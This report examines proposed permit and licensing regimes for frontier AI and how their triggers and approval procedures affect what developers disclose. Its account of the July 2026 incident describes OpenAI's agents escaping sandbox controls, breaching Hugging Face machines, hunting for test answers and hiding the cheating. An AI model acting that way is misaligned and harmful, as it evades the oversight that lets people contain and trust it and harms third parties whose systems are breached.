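# Permits and licenses for advanced AI development, and their effect on what developers disclose

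## What AI permits are and why people want them

An AI permit is an official approval that a company must have before it trains or releases an AI model. A permit regime is a set of rules that forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Governments have regulated new drugs, aircraft and nuclear power plants this way for decades. Since 2023, some lawmakers, researchers and AI executives have argued that the most capable AI systems should also require permits, and others have asked governments to stop some AI development altogether.

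Permits would also change what outsiders learn about AI models. A developer that needs a permit has to give the authority information it could otherwise keep private. But an alarming test result can lead the authority to deny approval, which gives the developer a reason not to run the test or not to record the result. Which effect is stronger depends on what needs approval, when it is needed, and who sees the evidence.

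### Models, stages and audiences

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT, that matches or exceeds the most capable models then available. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the term by danger, as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. Because nobody can reliably tell in advance which models will have such abilities, the paper advises regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models might, and to use the amount of computation spent on training as a first way to identify those models.

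Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will take, so lawmakers can use compute in a rule that must apply before the model exists. Compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability, because better data or a better algorithm can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

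During training, which can take several months, the developer's computers adjust the model until it performs well. Internal use comes next, often overlapping with training. Staff test the model and use it for the company's own coding and research. Release gives outsiders access, either through a service the company runs or through publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy. A permit can be required at any of these stages, most obviously at release, but a permit required only at release can come too late. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week users had posted them on several websites.

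Many supporters of permits worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. They are mostly concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at most cognitive tasks. Others worry more about the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, which doesn't require superintelligence.

Developers may disclose information to regulators, outside evaluators, or the public, and what suits one audience may be wrong for another. A regulator can demand trade secrets and keep them confidential. Outside evaluators, such as testing organizations or academic specialists, work with the model itself, usually on terms the developer sets. The public gets what the developer chooses or has to publish. Anderljung and colleagues want the results of outside tests to go to either the public or a regulator, with care taken to protect trade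 secrets and avoid spreading dangerous capabilities. They also warn that a regulator's files on frontier models would need protection from theft.

### Degrees of control

The loosest form of government involvement is voluntary testing. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that President Trump announced an agreement with AI executives on September 29, 2026. The executives promised third-party safety assessments of their models and stricter internal controls in place of new federal rules. Because the measures are voluntary, a company can drop them.

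Under a notification duty, a developer must tell an authority about a model but need not wait for an answer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models whose training compute passes 10^25 operations. Registration puts a company or facility on an official list before it operates, often with continuing obligations. Food factories that supply the US market must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but registration does not mean the agency has approved them.

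A license is an approval given to a company. A bank in the European Union needs one to operate, and supervisors can revoke it. A permit for an AI model would cover a single product, as drug approval does. A manufacturer may sell a new drug only after it has tested the drug and the regulator has accepted the results. Licenses and permits both require the developer to satisfy the authority before acting, whereas notification and registration let the developer proceed unless the authority finds a reason to intervene.

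A pause forbids a whole class of work temporarily, and a ban forbids it permanently. A US bill of March 2026, for example, would pause the building of AI data centers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* in September 2026, includes a permanent ban. No single company can lift a pause or a ban by disclosing information about its model, whereas under a permit regime a company must disclose information to go ahead.

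### How licensing became a proposal

In March 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The developers did not pause. Two months later a developer proposed something milder. On May 16, 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the license away. Altman also asked for safety standards, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and for audits by independent experts. (Altman's position has shifted since.)

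The two senators who led that hearing, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, turned the idea into a legislative outline in September 2023. Under their framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. To inform the public, the same framework would have developers disclose essential information about a model's training data, limits and safety, and the oversight body would keep a public database that included serious incidents.

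Between the hearing and the framework, Anderljung and colleagues published the first detailed academic case for licensing frontier models. The 24 authors came from universities and research institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all endorsed every claim. They start from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear that even the developer didn't expect; nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used; and models spread, either through leaks and theft or because competitors reproduce them within a year or two.

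To deal with this, a government first needs information, and the paper lists several ways to get it: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. None of these requires a permit. The paper brings in licensing only when it turns to enforcement. Fines and public reprimands punish a company after it has broken a rule, when a dangerous model may already have been released, whereas a license lets the regulator act beforehand.

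Anderljung and colleagues also consider which stage a license should cover. Licenses for release have the most precedents, including those for drugs. But they doubt that a release license is enough, since someone can steal a model before release, companies use models internally before the public sees them, and some models may never go on sale because the developer only wants the inventions they produce. A license for development could require security against theft and a risk assessment before a training run begins. Experimental aircraft in the United States already need a special certificate for test flights because the testing is itself dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues also expect that a regulator with power over development would see more of it and could update its rules sooner.

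The paper acknowledges the drawbacks. Rules that come too early may make poor standards hard to change, and the paperwork may slow safety research. Regulators who know less than the companies they supervise can end up serving those companies, and regulation can strengthen established firms. The paper therefore reserves licensing for activities with evidence of possible large-scale harm, where other approaches look inadequate. According to the paper, licensing could well be excessive for the models of 2023. Much of the later dispute is about whether AI has met the paper's conditions for licensing.

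In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, went beyond licensing. It published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The proposal resembles a permit regime because it forbids an activity until certain conditions are met, but no authority decides when they are met and no company can apply for permission.

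In a survey from the same month, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, so its figures should be compared with those of other pollsters.

### The moratorium bill, the July incident and the midterms

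On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would immediately halt construction of AI data centers across the United States. The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that AI does not raise electricity prices or damage communities and the environment (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards. When the bill was announced, more than 100 local communities had already passed their own moratoriums.

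People can support the bill for very different reasons, such as fear of extinction or anger about the cost of electricity. The bill affects AI models only indirectly, through the buildings that house the computers, and it contains no procedure for a developer to show that a particular model is safe.

Then, in July 2026, OpenAI had an accident while testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and they worked as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes what followed, based on OpenAI's technical report. The agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and turned an internal software server into a message board, where they exchanged technical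 information. Once online, they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, more than 1,000 agents took part, and they were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test and tried to hide the cheating.

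OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Hugging Face, the victim, had already published its own account the week before, without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26.

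Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed with headlines that the AI had gone rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had a task and cheated to complete it. On that reading, the incident is fairly good evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own models or promptly detect what they were doing, but weak evidence that machines rebel.

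The incident also bears on where a permit would have to apply. OpenAI said that an internal research model was mainly responsible. A permit for release would not have covered that model, but the development license that Anderljung and colleagues discuss might have. Representative Greg Casar responded by calling for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. A notification duty would be enough for the disclosure. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Henrys that Tolmo's agents already get similar results without the latest models. If that is right, rules for frontier models alone would leave out much of the danger.

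By the November 2026 midterm elections, AI had become a campaign issue, mostly because of data centers. They were a point of contention in Pennsylvania's race for governor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), The New York Times and Siena University polled 760 likely voters in the state from August 17 to 21. Six in ten did not want the country to build data centers for AI, although just over half of Republicans did. In Michigan, William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat partly because of local fears about data centers, and then also called for a pause on AI models. Sanders and Bannon, who agree on little else, both campaigned against the data centers.

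### What Americans tell pollsters

In a poll by The Associated Press and the research center NORC, published in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. Roughly three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans.

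People held these opinions before the July incident. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of people surveyed from February 17 to 23 said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Axios's *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that when YouGov polled 1,001 voters in July 2023, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

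The share of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026 whether they were concerned that future AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, and 73% were. When Politico's poll of September 13 to 15 asked how great the risk was, 63% of Americans chose an answer between moderate risk and near certainty, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. When the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters, between May 29 and June 3, whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 27% said yes. People can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) adds that just 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so nearly everyone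 who expected extinction gave priority to other issues. That was before July, and the number may have risen since.

Worries about work and money are at least as common and easier to trace to specific causes. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), as Texas Scorecard (2026) reports. By September, opposition had risen to 72%. A Politico poll found less opposition, with 37% for a local data center and 28% against, but support fell to 23% if the center added $5 to the monthly energy bill and to 12% if it added $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

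Concerns about electricity use and job losses are not arguments for permits, because requiring a permit doesn't change how much electricity a model uses or how many jobs it takes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points over a few months in 2026, while views on regulating AI hardly changed. This is evidence that the two kinds of opinion move separately.

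Some people who oppose local data centers, though, seem to be objecting to the AI inside them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI, offered voters a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no special rules for AI. The ban won by 57% to 21%. When the institute added safety, security and transparency requirements and some job protections to the second option, without mentioning electricity bills, support for the ban dropped to 38%.

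The questions that come closest to asking about permits are in the same survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Some questions made voters choose between two approaches, and others asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Proposal | For (%) | Against, or for the alternative (%) |
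|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71 | 13 |
| Formal review "like new drugs", or a light touch | 68 | 20 |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66 | 21 |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
| A formal review process before release | 65 | 19 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63 | 17 |
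| Federal national-security testing | 59 | 23 |

The comparison with new drugs is the closest to a permit, because drug companies need approval before they sell. Anderljung and colleagues cite two earlier polls with similar results. In January 2022, 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs, and a poll from spring 2023 found 70% support. The questions differ, so the results don't prove a trend, but a majority supported the idea each time. Among voters under 35, only 50% preferred required review to voluntary review.

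What voters understand by "review" is less certain. A government can require tests and read the results without having the power to refuse permission, in which case developers would only have to run the tests and report the results. The drug comparison implies that power, but most of the other wordings leave it open.

The table also shows that support for a policy depends heavily on the alternative. People prefer a ban on more powerful AI to no rules by a wide margin, but they prefer mandatory standards to a ban just as clearly. In a poll published in September 2026 by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, more than 1,300 likely voters could only support or oppose the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Support was 68% overall and 63% among Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. When Politico asked Americans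 to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. The gap was much narrower among people who voted for Trump in 2024, at 44% to 40%, as the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax reports in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

None of these pollsters asked whether a company should need permission to train a model. The AI Policy Institute came closest, finding that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Like a permit, that puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it does not specify who would judge the proof. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and in the AP-NORC poll about four in ten trusted neither political party on AI. Independent experts had more support. Public Citizen (2026) reports that 72% of adults in a September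 2025 Gallup survey wanted them to carry out safety tests.

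## Which models and companies need a permit

Lawmakers who want to require permits for frontier models have four main ways to specify which models or companies must apply. A compute trigger covers any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. A capability trigger covers models that show dangerous abilities in tests. A company trigger covers developers above a certain revenue or research budget, whatever models they build. Or the law can let a regulator add models or companies to a list case by case. The choice also affects disclosure, because developers must reveal different facts under each trigger to show whether they need a permit.

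### Counting training compute

Most current laws on frontier models use training compute to decide which models they cover. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that can handle a broad range of tasks counts as general-purpose from 10^23 operations and as a possible systemic risk from 10^25, as the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. California, New York and Illinois all chose 10^26, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. These laws require developers to report and manage risk. They don't require permits, but a permit system could use the same thresholds.

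To estimate training compute in advance, a developer needs two numbers. One is how many parameters, or weights, the model will have. The other is how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it will learn from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a rule of thumb:

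training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10^13 tokens. Its training needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the line in all three states. A model with 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens needs 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's 10^25. About 11% more text would take the smaller model across, so a developer planning a model of that size can choose which side to be on. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

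A regulator can check the compute figure from the hardware used. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations.

A developer that wants to prove it is under the compute threshold must therefore show the regulator either the size of the model and its training data, which companies often treat as trade secrets, or records of how many chips ran for how long. It gains little by not measuring its compute, since it has to plan and pay for the computing time anyway, but it can gain more by choosing what to leave out of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several open questions, including whether the total covers compute spent generating artificial training data, whether repeated operations count twice when a run fails and restarts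 from an earlier point, and whether all later use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. Each question has several defensible answers, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the one that keeps it below.

### What weakens a compute trigger

Algorithms improve fast enough to undermine any fixed compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, while training compute grows about fivefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews several estimates, including one based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that one, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 28 months. *The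 Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for efficiency gains, and at the top of that range the same drop would take less than seven months.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years with the gain for very small models, which could be only 20-fold at 10^16 operations. Most of the improvement came from changes that help at large scale. But 10^16 is one-billionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the result is weak evidence about developers just under it.

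A fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated in two ways. As companies spend more, it covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Dangerous capabilities also become possible below the threshold. Raising or lowering it fixes one problem but worsens the other. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25, saying it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. His objection is fair only if the danger is limited to the most advanced models.

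Developers have also come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, once took 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers estimated that everything after pretraining took 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to grow. The rule of thumb above leaves out the compute used to generate the model's attempts. California's law requires developers to include it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model's coding much more than one used for pretraining, and a compute total counts them equally.

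Compute used after training also affects what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft research paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, although they caution that the figure could be wrong. If it is right, o1-mini was the same size as the model in the example that needs 9 × 10^24 operations to train. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and none of them has to be near the compute threshold.

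*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute regimes and found that none imposes obligations based on inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 for most models but lowering it, perhaps to 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long inference. Ord also notes that the problem has a limit, since someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it.

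In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less compute. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute too, since a company could otherwise train a large model, distill it and release only the student. This works when one company owns both models, but a developer that imitates a competitor's model by collecting its answers can't know how much compute the competitor used.

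Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first step for finding models that deserve more scrutiny, because without them, rules meant for large companies would burden startups. That argument holds when a threshold only selects models for further scrutiny, but it is weaker when developers above the threshold must wait for a permit. Mistakenly including a model then delays its developer by months instead of adding some paperwork, and a dangerous model below the threshold needs no approval at all.

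### Measured capability and regulators' lists

A capability trigger is hard to apply because dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, although it seems to address the danger directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability, or loss of control. Under the framework, a government center would develop these methods later, together with the companies it evaluates.

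Regulators also can't easily use a capability trigger to decide whether a training run needs a permit before the run begins, because dangerous abilities tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A capability trigger works much better for release approval.

Under such a trigger, a developer has to reveal its test results and how hard it tried to get the model to perform well. A model can look weak because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The developer also gains more from ignorance than under any other trigger, since it has no result above the threshold if it never runs the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives perverse, particularly because the public depends on large developers to find out what their models can do.

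Taking the choice away from the developer would remove some of that incentive. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. His proposal would also let authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which models to test, perhaps by setting a low compute threshold. The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, favors a mixture of this kind. It would combine benchmark results, the number of commercial users and the level of risk, and update the thresholds over time, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines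 Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

With a list, officials decide which models or companies need a permit. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses none. In the United States, a Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the choice of a compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

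With a list, officials can respond to a new technique in weeks, and developers can't design a model to fall just below the threshold because there is no fixed threshold. But a list is hard to pass into law because it gives officials discretion. California's legislators at first wanted to let the attorney general adjust which developers their 2025 law covers. They later replaced that power with an annual report that makes recommendations to the legislature, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

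A developer that wants to get off a list, or stay off it, has to answer whatever the regulator asks, which could be more than any fixed rule would require. But officials can only list models and companies they know about, so a company that keeps a strong model for internal use benefits from saying little about it, unless the law also requires it to report such models.

### Regulating the company

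Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers instead of relying on the properties of particular models. Ball is a policy writer who later worked in the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

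They argue, in part, that the techniques behind frontier models can change within months while the group of companies that can afford to build them changes slowly, and that a legislator can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods. A high spending threshold also exempts startups and lets a small regulator concentrate on perhaps five to ten American firms.

The other part concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. A company might use several models together, none of which would be alarming alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They argue that drugs are different because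 a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. If they are right, the comparison with drug approval, which voters like, is a poor guide to AI.

Company-based rules also spare regulators from having to define a "new" model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company could report any major new capabilities it has found at regular intervals, and also report between those intervals when it makes a decision likely to produce a large gain in capabilities.

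This spending trigger helps disclosure because a company can show whether it is covered by opening its accounts. Test results don't affect coverage, so a company can't avoid needing a permit by not testing. It could still try to move spending around. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to consider splitting themselves into several firms, each below $1 billion, but argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one. Such a split would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Relabeling work is harder to spot. California officials recommended in November 2026 that companies report how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin warns in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the law will need a definition of such research that companies can't evade by relabeling their work.

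The best reply to Ball and Ramakrishnan is that dangerous capabilities won't stay limited to the developers who spend the most. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $100 million in 28 months, even if chips get no cheaper. The California Legislature anticipated this. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the point and admit that they have no very good answer. They maintain that the largest developers would still pose risks of their own, so rules for them would be necessary even if they were no longer sufficient.

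That defense works well for rules meant to gather evidence, which are mostly what Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, but less well for permits. A regime meant to keep dangerous models from being built fails if a company below the spending threshold can build one freely. A company-based trigger fits a license naturally, but a regime that approves individual models still needs rules for which of the company's models, or which changes to them, require approval, and this brings back the problem of defining a new model.

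Most of the duties in California's law apply only if a company's model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal FRONTIER Act also reserves its strictest rules for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. Revenue is a worse measure than spending in at least one respect, because a startup that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet has no revenue. A revenue threshold can also cover the wrong firms. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb adapts Qwen for customer service and the law counts the compute that Alibaba used, Airbnb might legally become a frontier developer.

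### Open-weight models and foreign developers

Open-weight models are hard to fit into any permit regime, as the Airbnb case shows. Alibaba has not said how much compute it used for Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the regulator can tell whether the adapted model is over 10^26 operations. In this case, Airbnb does benefit from not knowing. But if the law ignores the original developer's compute, a company can fine-tune a powerful open model and sell something close to the frontier without being covered. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Curl recommends counting the total compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuned versions of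 large models only when the fine-tuning itself passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million.

The more serious question is whether to let a developer publish a model's weights at all. A regulator can withdraw its approval of a model that runs on a company's own servers, and the company can then switch the model off, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. The regulator would have to get a permit for open release right the first time, and the permit would have to cover whatever other people might add through fine-tuning.

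Much of the industry opposes such limits. According to Masnick (2026), Nvidia organized an open letter defending open-weight models in July 2026, which OpenAI and Google signed after a few days' hesitation and Anthropic did not sign. Mowshowitz replies to such campaigns that no law can both let anyone publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. This follows if an open model can be catastrophic, but it doesn't settle whether any current open model is that dangerous.

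The state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based. A state has real power over a foreign company that sells subscriptions or wants American business customers, but much less over one that releases its weights online for free. The federal government has other tools, and in July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies that distill American models. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own engineers.

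### Tracking chips and data centers

Supporters of permits propose a way to detect evasion that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Large training runs need tens of thousands of specialized chips, and someone has to sell, house and power them. A government could require chip makers to report sales and data centers to report customers who run very large jobs. It would then learn of a training run even if the developer didn't report it. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

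Chip controls are also a way to constrain foreign developers who ignore American permits. Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centers. Some evidence suggests that shortages do limit Chinese developers. According to comments leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips, that Huawei could supply only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. A permit regime that relied on chip records would have missed that run unless the records tracked each chip after its sale and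 Thai data centers also reported their customers.

Tracking also gets harder as algorithms improve. If 30,000 chips take 96 days to reach 10^26 operations, 300 chips reach 10^24 in the same time, and far more organizations could assemble 300 chips without attracting attention. *The Closing Window* warns that efficiency gains would force governments to keep lowering the threshold for monitoring clusters, while dangerous training became possible on small, unmonitored ones. Compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

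## What an applicant must show and who decides

A developer that needs a permit has to convince whoever issues it that its model is safe enough. In 2024 several authors described how this might work, adapting the procedures governments use for aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. The most detailed design is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which follows the steps the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify a new type of aircraft. A new federal agency would review every model planned to use more than 10^26 operations of training compute, a threshold no known model had passed as of August 2024.

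### From first filing to approval

The developer first tells the regulator how much compute it plans to use. If that is above the threshold, the developer applies for authorization to train and may not start until the regulator agrees. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior inspectors handles the application.

The application describes the model, its training data and schedule, the safety measures during training and the security of every data center involved. The applicant must also predict, within a stated margin, how well the model will do on standard tests at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at intervals during training). The regulator uses this forecast to decide how much security and monitoring to require. A developer that overestimates the model's performance has to pay for precautions it didn't need. If the developer underestimates it, the board could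 stop the run, for instance when a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training.

The forecast gives the regulator something to check before the model exists. Developers can predict a model's general performance from its compute and data, but Salvador concedes that these predictions may miss abilities that appear suddenly, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

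During the months of training, the regulator and the developer agree on the final examination. The regulator lists requirements for the finished model, and the developer plans an experiment for each. In aviation, such requirements are very specific. A two-engine airliner that has climbed 400 feet after takeoff must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions when a design has unusual features. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32.

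After training, the developer runs the experiments and submits results as they arrive. The regulator gets full access to the model, including its weights, and repeats a sample of the experiments without telling the developer which ones. It can also run its own private tests. If the model fails a requirement, the board may ask for more evidence, or the developer may change the model or apply for a narrower use. A changed model must repeat many of the tests, so developers will often prefer the narrower use. The approval document lists the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal.

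Approval can be slow. Clinical trials of a drug can take a decade. Salvador's approach saves time by planning the tests during training, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the procedures US agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. A deadline for the regulator would help the applicant but could hurt safety. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects.

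### Safety cases

A list of requirements works well when the regulator knows what to require. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

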